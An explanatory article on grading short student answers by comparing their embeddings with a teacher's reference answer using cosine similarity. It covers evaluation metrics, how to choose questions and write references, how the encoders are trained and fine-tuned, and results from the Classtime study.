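# Grading short student answers by embedding similarity to a reference answer

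## How a computer compares an answer with a reference answer

In automatic short answer grading, a computer marks answers that students write in their own words, from a few words to about a paragraph long. It grades them on content, not style. One common method compares each answer with a reference answer, which is a correct answer usually written by the teacher. A language model turns both answers into lists of numbers (vectors), and a formula measures how close the vectors are. If they are close enough, the student's answer is marked right. The computer doesn't check facts or follow reasoning, so the method works only to the extent that this measured closeness corresponds to being right.

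Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Survey and Analysis for the Challenges in Computer Science to the Automation*, reviewed 57 papers and found that vector-based similarity was the most popular way of comparing texts. An example from *The Influence of Variance in Learner Answers on Automatic Content Scoring* (2019) shows why checking for identical wording is not enough. The reference answer defines voltage as the difference in electrical states between two terminals. One student wrote nearly the same thing, but with the misspelling "electrial stat". Another wrote of a "measurement" between the states of a battery's positive and negative terminals. Neither answer matches the reference exactly, and a teacher could not list every acceptable wording in advance.

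Essay scoring is a different task because an essay's mark usually depends on style, grammar and spelling as well as content. *The Influence of Variance in Learner Answers on Automatic Content Scoring* excludes essays for that reason. Haller, Aldea and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Survey on Automated Short Answer Grading with Deep Learning*, and add that graders usually mark a short answer against a reference answer. Length is a less precise way to tell short answers from essays. In ASAP-SAS, a standard collection of short answers from a 2012 grading competition, the average answer has about 40 to 50 words, but the longest has 325.

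### One question, from reference answer to mark

Schneider, Richner and Riser (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers*, worked with about 10 million answers from Classtime, an online testing tool that teachers use in many subjects and languages. One question in their data asks students to define "business manager". The teacher's reference answer, with its original errors, is "handles finances and accordingly as a part of a artist team". One student replied "handles money and accounting on artists team". The two answers share only the words "handles", "and" and "team".

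The software first joins the question to the reference answer and, separately, to the student's answer. It then passes each of the two texts separately through an encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector called an embedding. Texts with similar meaning get similar vectors. Schneider and colleagues used two multilingual encoders, multilingual BERT and LaBSE, and trained both further on answers that teachers had already marked. In their basic set-up, the model's last layer had 128 outputs, so each text becomes a list of 128 numbers. The individual numbers don't have labels such as "mentions money", and the software uses them only to compare the two lists.

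This student's answer has a similarity of 0.992. The computer then compares that figure with a threshold, the similarity above which an answer counts as right. The thresholds that gave the highest accuracy for the four versions of the model were between 0.608 and 0.754, so the answer passes under any of them, and the teacher had also marked it right. Another question in the same data asks for the correct form of "sit" in a sentence where the reference answer is "sitting". The replies "to sit" and "set" have similarities of 0.507 and 0.455, so both fail, and the teacher had also marked them wrong.

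Other systems vary this method. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) describes a grader that embeds only the two answers and uses their similarity as the grade, with no threshold. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Transfer Learning Models on Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Gaddipati, Nair and Plöger, 2020) fitted a curve that converts similarities into grades from 0 to 5. Schneider and colleagues also tried two thresholds and left answers whose similarity fell between them for the teacher to grade.

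Instead of encoding the two texts separately, a program can give both to BERT, the language model behind many of these encoders, and get a score for the pair. Separate encoding is much faster when there are many pairs to compare. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) calculates that finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million runs of the model, or 65 hours, with joint scoring, and about 5 seconds with separate embeddings. A teacher with thirty answers and one reference answer saves almost nothing, because joint scoring takes thirty runs and separate encoding takes thirty-one. The saving matters when a program compares student answers with each other or with a large stock of reference answers. However, separate encoding prevents the model from comparing the texts word by word. In the paper's tests on arguments about topics absent from the training data, it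 scored about 7 points lower than joint scoring on a 100-point scale.

### The cosine calculation

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors a and b the formula is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product of a and b. The computer multiplies the first number of a by the first number of b, the second by the second, and so on, then adds the results. The bottom is the length of a times the length of b, where each length is the square root of the sum of that vector's squared entries.

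As a simplified example, suppose the encoder gives the reference answer the two-number vector (3, 4) and a student's answer the vector (4, 3). Their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, 24/(5×5) = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. If a second student's answer has the vector (−4, 3), its dot product with the reference vector is 3×(−4) + 4×3 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the vectors are at a right angle. Similarity ranges from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions to 1 for vectors that point the same way.

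The cosine depends only on the vectors' directions. Doubling (4, 3) to (8, 6) gives 48/50, which is still 0.96. Many programs therefore scale every vector to length 1 first, and the cosine is then the dot product, as *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) notes. In the example, this gives 0.6×0.8 + 0.8×0.6 = 0.96. Some papers, including *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (2020), which introduced LaBSE, use the angle instead of its cosine, so figures labelled "similarity" in two papers may not be on the same scale.

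In one published example, Schneider and colleagues list a similarity of 0.788 for a student who answered "sitting", exactly as in the reference answer. The same encoder should produce identical vectors for identical texts, and the formula would then give a similarity of 1. Presumably the model received something slightly different from the texts in print, or the listed figures are not plain cosines.

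A similarity of 0.96 doesn't mean that the student has earned 96% of the marks or that a teacher would have a 96% chance of accepting the answer. One reason is that the scale depends on the model. The best threshold for LaBSE was 0.608 with one group of training settings and 0.753 with another, so an answer at 0.70 would pass with the first and fail with the second. Gaddipati and colleagues report similarities between 0.00001 and 0.1 on a collection of answers whose average grade was 4.17 out of 5.

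The other reason is that texts can be similar in ways that have little to do with the mark. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer, 2026) examined 992 solutions from a thermodynamics exam. A language model transcribed them in five styles, and nine encoders turned the transcriptions into vectors. Solutions with similar vectors tended to have similar human marks, but the relationship was modest for every encoder and transcription style. The study compared long worked solutions with each other, not with a reference answer, so its numbers don't carry over to one-sentence replies. But the same explanation probably applies to them: two texts can agree in nearly everything and still differ in a sign or a unit that decides the mark.

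### Measuring how well a grader does

All the usual measures compare the computer's marks with a human's. Take ten answers, of which the teacher marks six right and four wrong, and suppose the computer's marks fall out like this:

| | Teacher: right | Teacher: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer: right | 5 | 2 |
| Computer: wrong | 1 | 2 |

The computer makes two false passes, which are wrong answers that it marks right ("false positives" in most papers), and one false fail, a right answer that it marks wrong (a "false negative"). Accuracy is the share of all answers on which the computer and teacher agree, here 7 out of 10. Precision is the share of the computer's passes that were right answers, 5 out of 7 or 0.71. Recall is the share of right answers that the computer passed, 5 out of 6 or 0.83.

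Precision and recall can also be calculated for the mark "wrong". Of the 3 answers the computer marked wrong, 2 were actually wrong, so precision is 2/3. It identified 2 of the 4 wrong answers, so recall is 2/4. F1 is the harmonic mean of a mark's precision and recall, which is 0.77 for "right" and 0.57 for "wrong". Weighted F1 averages these two scores, weighting each by the share of answers that actually deserve that mark, which gives 0.6×0.77 + 0.4×0.57 = 0.69.

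Accuracy can make a grader look better than it is when most answers are right. If 90 of 100 students answer correctly, a program that passes everyone has an accuracy of 0.90 but detects no wrong answers. Precision and recall are less likely to mislead in this way, provided the paper reports them for both right and wrong answers. The best model of Schneider and colleagues had an accuracy of 0.865. For right answers, its precision was 0.85 and its recall 0.90, so 15 of every 100 answers it passed were wrong, and it failed 10 of every 100 right ones.

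A measure of agreement for marks on a scale should account for the size of each error. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures agreement corrected for chance and weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two marks. Suppose the teacher gives three answers 0, 1 and 2 marks. If the computer gives 0, 1 and 1, the average squared gap is 1/3. Pairing the two sets of marks at random would give an average of 1, so QWK is 1 − (1/3)/1 = 0.67. If the computer gives 0, 1 and 0, the average squared gap and the random average are both 4/3, so QWK is 0, even though two of the three marks match the teacher's.

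Correlation (Pearson's r, from −1 to 1) measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together along a straight line. If the teacher gives three answers 1, 2 and 3 and the computer gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though each of the computer's marks is two too high. Root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, does reflect this difference and is 2 here. It gives extra weight to large errors, so errors of 0, 0 and 3 give an RMSE of 1.73, while errors of 1, 1 and 1 give 1.

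An RMSE means little without a baseline for comparison, so *Focusing on Students, not Machines* includes one that always predicts the average grade. Gaddipati and colleagues' best model reached an RMSE of 0.978 on a five-point scale. Judging from their correlations and errors, giving every student the average grade would have scored roughly 1.1, so the model was only slightly better.

The measure a paper reports depends largely on its data. The results Haller and colleagues collected are mostly accuracy or F1 for two sets of science answers with labels such as "correct" and "contradictory", QWK for ASAP-SAS, and correlation and RMSE for computer science answers from the University of North Texas. A QWK of 0.79 and an accuracy of 0.79 are not equally good results.

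### From shared words to sentence encoders

Computer marking began with essays in the 1960s, when Page predicted teachers' ratings of 276 high-school essays from features that a machine could count. Early graders of short answers looked for matching words, and Süzen, Gorban and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Short Answer Grading and Feedback Using Text Mining Methods*, still predicted marks from how much of the reference answer's vocabulary a student had used. Counting words misses synonyms and can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", which have a cosine of 1 because their word counts are identical. Latent semantic analysis handles synonyms by compressing a large table of which words occur in which documents, so that words from similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Mohler and Mihalcea (2009), in *Text-to-text Semantic Similarity for Automatic Short Answer Grading*,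 ran the first broad comparison of such measures, on 630 answers to 21 computer science questions. The cosine of weighted word counts correlated with human grades at 0.36. Latent semantic analysis, trained on computing articles from Wikipedia and supplemented with words from the highest-scoring student answers, reached 0.51, compared with 0.64 between two human markers. With a fitted threshold, the same system made the right accept-or-reject decision 92% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret without the share of acceptable answers. In a later, larger version of the data, half the grades were 4.5 or higher out of 5, so accepting every answer would have done well.

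Transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT, arrived in 2017 and produce word vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence. They did not improve grading by themselves. Gaddipati and colleagues added up BERT's word vectors for each answer and got a correlation of only 0.32 on the North Texas data, compared with 0.59 for an older system that combined word weights with answer length. Reimers and Gurevych had already found a likely reason. Averaged BERT vectors matched human judgements of sentence similarity less well than averages of older, context-free word vectors did (55 against 61 on a 100-point scale). The score rose to 75 after they trained BERT further on pairs of sentences to make the cosines between its embeddings meaningful. LaBSE, released in 2020, produces similar embeddings for sentences that mean the same thing in different languages. Schneider and colleagues applied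 it to grading in 2022, but Haller and colleagues concluded that year that the best graders combined learned embeddings with hand-made features such as word overlap. Large language models now mark answers directly, from instructions. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* studies such graders and uses the cosine between answer and reference answer as one of several features, along with shared words and the number of parts of the reference answer that the student left out.

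## Choosing the questions and writing the reference answers

A teacher first has to decide which questions to mark by similarity and what to put in the reference answers. Both decisions depend on how much the correct answers to a question can differ. Horbach and Zesch, in *The Influence of Variance in Learner Answers on Automatic Content Scoring*, separate conceptual variety, which is the number of different ideas that count as right, from the number of ways to word each idea, misspellings included. "Name one state that borders Mexico" has four correct answers: California, Arizona, New Mexico and Texas. An encoder is built to handle different wordings of the same idea, but "Texas" and "Arizona" are different ideas, so a teacher who wants to accept both should supply both as reference answers.

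Wrong answers vary too, usually more than right ones. When asked to name the economic system of the United States, many people wrote something about democracy or the dollar, and others made many different, rarer mistakes. A program that compares answers only with correct references needs no list of these mistakes, as long as they are further from the reference than the right answers are. That may not be true of "Vienna", a likely wrong answer to "Where was Mozart born?", because it has a lot in common with "Salzburg".

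### Which questions suit the method

These four sample questions run from suitable to unsuitable:

| Question | Ideas that count as right | Wordings of each idea | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do we call the process by which plants make sugar using light? | One | Very few | Good, but a list of spellings may do as well |
| What is voltage? | One | Many | Good |
| Why does a metal spoon feel colder than a wooden one in the same room? | One chain of two or three steps | Many | Doubtful, unless the teacher splits it into steps |
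| Should schools ban phones? Give reasons. | No fixed number | Unlimited | Poor |

When the answer is a named term, simpler software can already do much of the grading. *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses ePIRLS* (2024) reports that the coding system for PISA, the international school survey, gives a new answer the verified mark of an identical earlier one, and that this covers about 25% of text responses. Embeddings help most with definition questions, because students can express the same idea in many ways.

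The spoon question is harder. A full answer explains that both spoons are at the same temperature, that metal conducts heat better, and that it therefore draws heat from the hand faster. A student may leave out one step or get it backwards, and a single similarity score can't show which mistake the student made. On the phone question, a student who argues well for the opposite view could score low simply for disagreeing with the reference. Horbach and Zesch place such questions closer to essay scoring, because how a student expresses an opinion may matter more than the opinion itself.

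Answer length is a quick guide to how hard a question is to score. Horbach and Zesch found that questions with shorter answers were easier to score on average, though questions with answers of equal length still varied a lot in difficulty. Their experiments used classifiers trained on marked answers, and they only expect the same to hold for similarity. They also describe Padó's work on German computer science questions, where questions that asked students to remember or understand something produced less varied answers than questions that asked for analysis. The teacher has to use knowledge of the course to judge which kind a question is, because a question that seems to ask for analysis tests memory instead if the class has already done the analysis together.

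Any question is harder to grade on a finer scale. In a 2013 competition on science answers, the best weighted F1 was 0.720 when systems separated right from wrong, and 0.547 when they chose among five labels. If two teachers give the same mark only 90% of the time, researchers usually treat 90% as the best a computer can do, so it is worth asking a colleague to mark a sample before automating a question. The choice of questions still matters with a more capable grader. Frohn, Burleigh and Chen (2025), in *Automated Scoring of Short Answer Questions with Large Language Models*, found that several models predicted human marks almost perfectly on many high-school maths and English questions, but did worse on others.

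### One reference answer or several

Suppose the question is "Name one way to make sugar dissolve faster in water", the only reference is "heat the water", and the threshold is 0.70. A student writes "stir it". A simplified encoder with two-number vectors represents the reference as (1, 0) and the student's answer as (5, 12). Their cosine similarity is 5/13, or 0.38, so a correct answer fails. If the teacher adds a second reference, "stir the mixture", with the vector (0, 1), the student's similarity to it is 12/13, or 0.92, and the answer passes.

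The program has to use the higher of the two similarities here, because their average, 0.65, would still fail the student for not mentioning heat. With the higher similarity and a fixed threshold, an extra correct reference can only turn fails into passes. This reduces false fails, and any new mistakes are false passes.

False fails seem to be the larger problem when references are incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), language models judged 624 answers to factual questions against references. They wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete, and wrongly accepted 5. These were not students' answers, and embedding similarity is a cruder comparison than a language model's judgment, so the share of false passes could be much higher with embeddings.

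How much extra references help depends on the encoder. *Short Answer Grading Using One-shot Prompting and Text Similarity Scoring Model* (Yoon, 2023) used four science and biology questions from ASAP-SAS and added references from 16 marked answers per question. With an off-the-shelf encoder, the extra references raised accuracy from 0.44 to 0.52, still slightly below the 0.53 achieved by giving every answer the most common mark. Training the encoder further on answers to these questions raised accuracy to 0.67 without the extra references and 0.68 with them, perhaps because the trained encoder had already learned which wordings express the same idea. This suggests that teachers' time is better spent writing references for different ideas before adding multiple versions of the same one.

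Students' own answers are a good place to find those ideas. In *Short answer grading with sentence similarity and a few given grades*, Desmarais, Bakhtiari and colleagues have the teacher first mark about 15 answers to each question. They point out that this lets the teacher revise the reference when a student gives a valid explanation the teacher hadn't thought of. *BERT-Enhanced HyperGAT with Siamese Networks and Reference Answer Set* (2026) automates part of the search. Its software sorted the full-mark answers to one biology question into four groups by their embeddings and took a representative answer from each. Removing these four references lowered the system's accuracy of 0.799 by 4.34%. *RefGrader* (2025) takes a similar approach to competition mathematics, where a language model groups known solutions, finds the group most like the student's proof and marks the proof against it.

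### Typical wrong answers and the nearest reference

A teacher can also store wrong answers as references, each with its mark. The program then gives the student's answer the mark of the most similar reference. For example, a student asked to define voltage might confuse it with current and write "the flow of electricity in a wire". If this answer has a similarity of 0.78 to the correct definition, it passes a threshold of 0.70. But if the references also include "voltage is how much charge flows", marked wrong, and the answer has a similarity of 0.90 to that, the program correctly marks the answer wrong.

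If an answer is graded by its nearest reference, an irrelevant answer gets full marks when it happens to lie slightly closer to a right reference than to any wrong one. Yoon's system guards against this by requiring both that the nearest reference be a right one and that the similarity be above 0.5. Since nobody can list every mistake, a minimum similarity seems sensible whenever wrong references are used.

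The wrong references should be mistakes that students make, so marked student answers are again the natural source. Boonsarngsuk, Arpanantikul and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sampling Strategies for Similarity-Based Short Answer Scoring*, tested this on nine questions from statistics and computer architecture courses at a Thai university. A teacher marks 30% of the answers, and every other answer takes the mark of the nearest marked answer. In earlier work, a set balanced across the marks had beaten a random set, but they point out that nobody can choose a balanced set before the marks are known. Their software instead groups the unmarked answers by their embeddings and picks the one nearest the centre of each group for the teacher to mark. This gave a QWK of 0.68, compared with 0.61 for references picked at random and 0.72 for a second human marker.

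Those figures overstate the method's accuracy, because they include the 30% of answers that a human had marked. The average error with grouped references was 0.64 points on a scale of 0 to 5. If the hand-marked answers contributed no error, the average for the rest was 0.64/0.7, or about 0.91 points, compared with 0.69 for the second human marker. The program was therefore probably less accurate than the second human on the answers it marked itself.

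The choice of references also affects individual students' marks. When Boonsarngsuk and colleagues repeated the random selection, an answer's marks from two runs were within a quarter of a point of each other only 63% of the time. Choosing references so that no answer was far from its nearest reference raised this to 91%.

### How long to make a reference

Teachers tend to add background and consequences to model answers so that students learn from them, but this can make a brief correct answer lose its mark. Word counts show why, using arithmetic that is easy to check. Asked "Why do we see lightning before we hear thunder?", a student replies "light is faster than sound". A short reference, "light travels faster than sound", shares four words with the reply. Each text has five different words, so the cosine is 4/√(5×5), or 0.80.

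A longer reference might be "Light travels faster than sound, so the flash reaches our eyes at once while thunder takes several seconds to arrive." It has 20 different words but still shares only four with the student's answer, so the cosine falls to 4/√(5×20), or 0.40, although the answer is just as correct. A sentence encoder doesn't count words, so its scores would differ, but the added facts still change the reference's vector, and nothing in the student's answer matches them.

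A reference should be about as long as a good student's answer and contain only what earns the mark. In the North Texas data, the references average 15 to 20 words, close to the length of a typical answer. The teacher can keep the fuller explanation for feedback. The reference usually doesn't need to restate the question either, particularly if the software encodes the question along with each answer. But a reference can also be too short. For example, the single word "heat" leaves out which way the heat flows.

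### Answers worth several points

When a question asks for several points, a single reference answer often can't represent every correct response. The biology question in *BERT-Enhanced HyperGAT with Siamese Networks and Reference Answer Set* asks for four steps in protein synthesis, and the mark scheme lists eight acceptable elements. A student can choose four of the eight in 70 ways. Four references can't represent all of these combinations directly, but eight short references, one per element, cover the mark scheme if the program matches each part of the student's answer separately.

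Yoon's system does this. One ASAP-SAS question describes an experiment on acid rain and asks for three pieces of information that someone would need to repeat it. A student mentions the start and end times, the amount of vinegar and the size of each sample. GPT-3.5, an older language model, extracts the three parts, and the encoder compares each one with the stored right and wrong references. Each part earns 0 or 1, and the total is the mark. The human annotator gave a point only for the vinegar. GPT-3.5 extracted 195 of 216 parts correctly, so most of the system's errors probably arose in the matching. The system's overall QWK was 0.73, against 0.88 for a model trained on 5,226 marked answers.

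Yoon's rule adds up the parts with no penalty for wrong ones, so a student loses nothing by adding guesses. It also scores each part separately, so a student who mentions "the amount of vinegar" and then "how much vinegar they poured" might earn two points for one idea. A program could prevent this by letting each reference count only once.

Splitting the reference is easier than splitting the answer. To find what a student left out, *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* cuts the reference at punctuation marks and discards pieces of fewer than three words or symbols. This rule would discard every item in a reference like "iron; nickel; cobalt", so a teacher who wants to give part marks should write each point as a phrase of at least three words. *SteLLA* (2025) has a language model mark an answer point by point, using questions based on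 the teacher's reference and mark scheme.

### Mistakes in the reference

Unlike a student's spelling mistake, a mistake in the reference answer affects every comparison, so marking more students doesn't average it out. If the teacher writes that metal conducts heat "worse" than wood, answers that repeat the error become more similar to the reference and correct answers become less similar.

A typo in the reference answer is usually less serious, because it leaves most of the meaning intact. The reference for "business manager" in the previous section contained language errors, and a correct answer still reached 0.992. But a typo can shift all the similarities slightly, which can change the result for students near the threshold. If it lowers every similarity by 0.05 and the threshold is 0.70, everyone who would have scored between 0.70 and 0.75 now fails. The cause is hard to spot from the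 marks, since most of the class is unaffected.

Bad references also make graders that can reason less accurate. *Cliff* (2026) had a language model look for the first mistake in worked solutions. The model was right more than 90% of the time with a correct reference solution and did worse with a deliberately wrong one. *Cliff* therefore uses a reference solution only after an automatic check confirms it. For short answers, a language model can help check the references. *Towards LLM-Based Autograding for Short Textual Answers* used a 2023 version of ChatGPT to look for careless errors in the instructor's own answers and for correct alternatives that the course hadn't covered.

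### References written by language models

Language models can write extra references in seconds, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Bexte and Zesch (2025) ran the most direct test in *Is Lunch Free Yet?*. They had DeepSeek-v2, a small language model from 2024, make up student answers to 84 school science questions, with 100 answers for each of five labels from "correct" to "non-domain". A fine-tuned encoder then gave each real student's answer the label of the nearest reference. F1, averaged equally over the five labels, was 0.55 when the references were real marked answers and 0.28 when they were a matching sample of generated ones.

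Wrong labels were the main reason the generated answers didn't help at first. For each of three questions, people checked 250 generated answers, and found that only 24%, 44% and 46% of the supposedly correct ones were correct. After they relabelled all 250, average F1 on these questions rose from 0.06 to 0.58, compared with 0.50 from about 40 real answers per question. This required marking about six times as many answers, so a teacher who already has 40 student answers would do better to mark those. Generated answers make more sense before a question's first use, when no student answers exist.

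They were also about twice as long as the students' answers, averaging 125 characters compared with 65, although the instructions asked for at most 20 words. Current models are much stronger and would very likely make fewer factual mistakes, but the teacher would still have to read the references to find the wrong ones. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* checked answers to 75 generated questions by hand and found 85% of GPT-4o's correct and 75% of the smaller Llama-3-8B's. At GPT-4o's rate, about one question in seven would have a wrong reference.

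Rewording a correct reference should be safer than inventing new answers, since the model starts from something true, but the gain may be small. Desmarais and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.717 on the North Texas data using one reference and 15 teacher-marked answers per question, compared with 0.779 for an earlier system that generated several versions of the expected answer. The systems differ in other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of rewording, but it gives no reason to prefer generated versions to a few teacher-marked answers.

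Recent work often uses generated answers to train a grader rather than as stored references. In *BERT-Enhanced HyperGAT with Siamese Networks and Reference Answer Set*, GPT-4 wrote extra training answers for the two highest marks, which few students had earned, and QWK rose from 0.584 to 0.880. *Semantic Grading of Written Answers in Low-Resource Language Bangla* (2026) uses one model to write good, partial, plausible and bad answers for each reference, and a second model to mark them. The "plausible" answers use much of the reference's wording but get the concept wrong, so a teacher might want to store answers like these as wrong answers for nearest-reference marking. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) uses language models to write sample solutions for ASAP-SAS, which has none.

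## Choosing and training the model that produces the embeddings

A school or software company has to choose an encoder to turn the reference answers and the students' answers into vectors. It can use a published encoder unchanged or fine-tune one by training it further on marked student answers. Either way, the encoder's earlier training, which had nothing to do with grading, largely determines which texts get similar vectors.

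### How multilingual BERT learns from hidden words

Google trained multilingual BERT on Wikipedia articles in more than 100 languages. Nobody had to label the articles, because the main exercise is to guess words that the software has hidden:

1. The software splits a passage into words and pieces of words and hides 15% of them.
2. The network gives every position in the passage a vector and revises it layer by layer. In each layer, a position's new vector takes in information from the other positions, with weights that depend on the words there. This is why "charge" ends up with different vectors in "electric charge" and "delivery charge".
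3. From the last vector at each hidden position, the network calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary.
4. The software looks up the hidden word and adjusts the network slightly so that this word would get a higher probability next time.

Suppose the passage is "plants make sugar using ___" and the network gives "light" a probability of 0.25. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.25, or 1.39. If later training raises the probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.69. During training, BERT also predicts whether one sentence directly followed another in the original text.

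The result is one vector per word, but a grader needs one per answer, so Schneider and colleagues averaged the word vectors. If the words of "heat the water" had the vectors (4, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 4), the answer's embedding would be (2, 2). Every word has the same weight in this average, so "the" counts as much as "heat". Word order still has some influence, because each word's vector depends on the words around it.

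Averaging doesn't give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. The hidden-word exercise never compares an English sentence with its German translation, so it doesn't train the network to make their vectors similar. It even favors different vectors, since the language of a passage is a very good clue to its missing words. As a simplified example, suppose the first number in each vector mostly reflects the language and the second the meaning. "Heat the water" is (3, 2), "cool the water" is (3, 1), and "Erhitze das Wasser", the German for "heat the water", is (−1, 2). The two English sentences have a cosine of 0.96, while the two sentences with the same meaning have a cosine of 0.12. If "heat the water" were the reference answer, the wrong English answer would score higher than the correct German one.

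### Training on pairs of sentences

The hidden-word exercise doesn't train whole-sentence vectors for comparison even within one language, which is why averaged BERT vectors did so poorly in the tests by Reimers and Gurevych. Their Sentence-BERT adds a round of training on pairs of sentences, which people had labelled by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The same encoder reads each sentence separately. A small extra layer predicts the label from the two averaged vectors, and training adjusts the encoder to reduce the errors in these predictions. The first Sentence-BERT models were English, but Reimers and Gurevych later made multilingual ones by training a new encoder on translations. It learned to give both an English sentence and its translation the vector that an existing English encoder gave the English sentence.

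LaBSE also uses two copies of one encoder, but its pairs are translations collected from web pages. The encoder first learns to predict hidden words in text that includes 17 billion sentences from Wikipedia and the wider web. It then trains on batches of the translation pairs, learning to give each sentence a higher similarity to its own translation than to any other translation in the batch.

Take a batch of three. An English sentence has a similarity of 0.8 to its own translation and of 0.6 and 0.5 to the other two. The usual loss, or penalty, for such a comparison is

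loss = −ln [ e^(0.8/t) / (e^(0.8/t) + e^(0.6/t) + e^(0.5/t)) ]

where t is a constant called the temperature. With t = 0.1 the fraction is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If training lowers the two wrong similarities to 0.3 and 0.2, the loss drops to about 0.01. LaBSE uses a slightly stricter version that subtracts a margin from the true pair's similarity first, so a translation has to win by a clear distance.

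Because LaBSE is trained on translations, it could in principle compare a student's answer in Ukrainian with a reference answer in English. What it later learns from marked answers in one language is also more likely to carry over to another. But student answers usually don't match the reference as closely as a translation matches its original, so this training teaches the encoder little about how far an answer can depart from the reference and still be right.

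### Why similarities often bunch at high values

Off-the-shelf encoders often give high similarities to texts that have little in common. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which embeddings form "narrow cones", meaning that nearly all the vectors point in roughly the same direction. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have opposite second numbers, but their cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 because they share a large first number. After subtracting the shared part, (3, 0), from both, the cosine is −1.

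The loss in the translation example does little to prevent this, because it depends only on the differences between similarities. If the three similarities were 0.95, 0.75 and 0.65 instead of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the loss would still be 0.17. A low temperature makes bunching more likely, because small differences are then enough to make the loss low. With t = 0.01, a true pair at 0.90 and a single wrong pair at 0.85 give a loss below 0.01, so training does little to move them further apart.

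Embeddings of answers to a single exam question cluster even more tightly, since nearly all the answers are about the same thing. Encoding the question along with each answer makes them more similar still. Suppose a question has ten different words, and the reference answer and the student's answer are one word each. If the student's word is completely wrong, the two texts still share ten of their eleven words, so their cosine similarity on plain word counts is 10/11, or about 0.91.

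When scores are bunched together, a threshold can still separate right answers from wrong ones, as 0.90 does if right answers score 0.93 and wrong ones 0.88. But bunching causes trouble for anyone who reads the similarity as a grade or copies a threshold from another model. Schechter Vera and colleagues therefore added a training penalty equal to the squared similarity of unrelated texts, so an unrelated pair at 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.64 and one at 0.1 gets 0.01. They also penalised similarities that were out of range for matching texts and for near misses, to make the scores more usable with thresholds. This should help with irrelevant answers, but two answers to the same question are related texts, so they will probably still score fairly high.

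### Fine-tuning on marked answers

Fine-tuning can correct for much of this, because it trains the encoder on the distinction that matters, between answers that teachers accept and answers that they don't. Schneider and colleagues calculated the similarity of each marked answer to its reference in the same way as for grading. The loss depends on the teacher's mark:

- for a right answer, loss = 1 − cos
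- for a wrong answer, loss = max(0, cos − margin)

The margin was initially 0.2. With that margin, an answer with a cosine of 0.7 has a loss of 0.3 if the teacher marked it right and 0.5 if the teacher marked it wrong. The software averages the loss over each batch of 32 answers, then changes the encoder's weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training moves right answers towards a cosine of 1 and wrong answers down to 0.2, where their loss is zero, so the encoder doesn't waste capacity on pushing wrong answers even further away.

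The replies "to sit" and "set" from the first section, with similarities of 0.507 and 0.455, would have losses of 0.307 and 0.255 under this rule. Both already fail, as they should, but training would keep lowering their similarities because the loss measures distance from an ideal value and does not depend on the threshold, which comes later.

It also tends to produce extreme similarities. Suppose that teachers accept answers with a small spelling mistake 60% of the time, and that the encoder has no information about which teachers are lenient. Giving these answers a cosine of 0.6 produces an average loss of 0.6×0.4 + 0.4×0.4 = 0.40, while a cosine of 1 reduces it to 0.6×0 + 0.4×0.8 = 0.32. Training therefore pushes their similarity towards 1, just as it does for answers that every teacher would accept. A fine-tuned similarity of 0.99 can come from either kind of answer, which is another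 reason not to read it as a probability.

Schneider and colleagues froze the encoder's first eight layers and trained only the later ones, which preserves much of its general language knowledge and reduces the computation needed for training. They also cut questions off after 128 characters and answers after 64. Most answers in their data are short enough for this not to matter, but some questions are too long. One question, about a boy who collected 235 stamps last week and 12 more than that this week, is cut off at "12 stamps more than he", leaving out the question of how many he collected in total. The grader can often work without the missing words because it still has the reference answer, but a course with long questions or paragraph-length answers would need higher limits.

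### The Classtime study

In 2020, Vittorini and colleagues compared BERT embeddings of student and reference answers by cosine similarity. They reported 87% accuracy using embeddings alone, on a small set of answers in one language from a data science class. Schneider and colleagues later tested the method on the far larger and more varied Classtime data, which contain about 10 million answers to 990,000 questions that teachers wrote for their own classes or took from a library. Many students gave identical answers, and removing the duplicates left 4.3 million.

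More than half of the questions, about 523,000, are in Ukrainian. English, Russian and German make up most of the rest, and the four languages together account for about 97%. The study therefore provides much less evidence about other languages, such as Italian (624 questions) and Turkish (447). Most answers are a few words long. Many questions are grammar drills ("write down 3 forms") or sums, and others come from subjects such as biology, law and art. A good part of the task is therefore closer to checking a verb form than to recognising a paraphrase, which is what makes similarity attractive for grading explanations of voltage and heat.

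The researchers split the data by question, keeping all the answers to each question together. They used 10,000 questions for adjusting the models, another 10,000 for the final test, and the remaining 970,000 or so for training. No test question appeared in the training data, so the encoder could not have memorised its accepted answers. This makes the test much harder than one in which the model has already seen other students' answers to the same question, and much more useful to a teacher with a new exam. However, the collection contains so many grammar drills that a test question probably closely resembled many training questions.

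These are the shares of test answers on which the grader and the teacher agreed:

| Encoder | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 84.5% | 85.3% |
| LaBSE | 85.3% | 86.5% |

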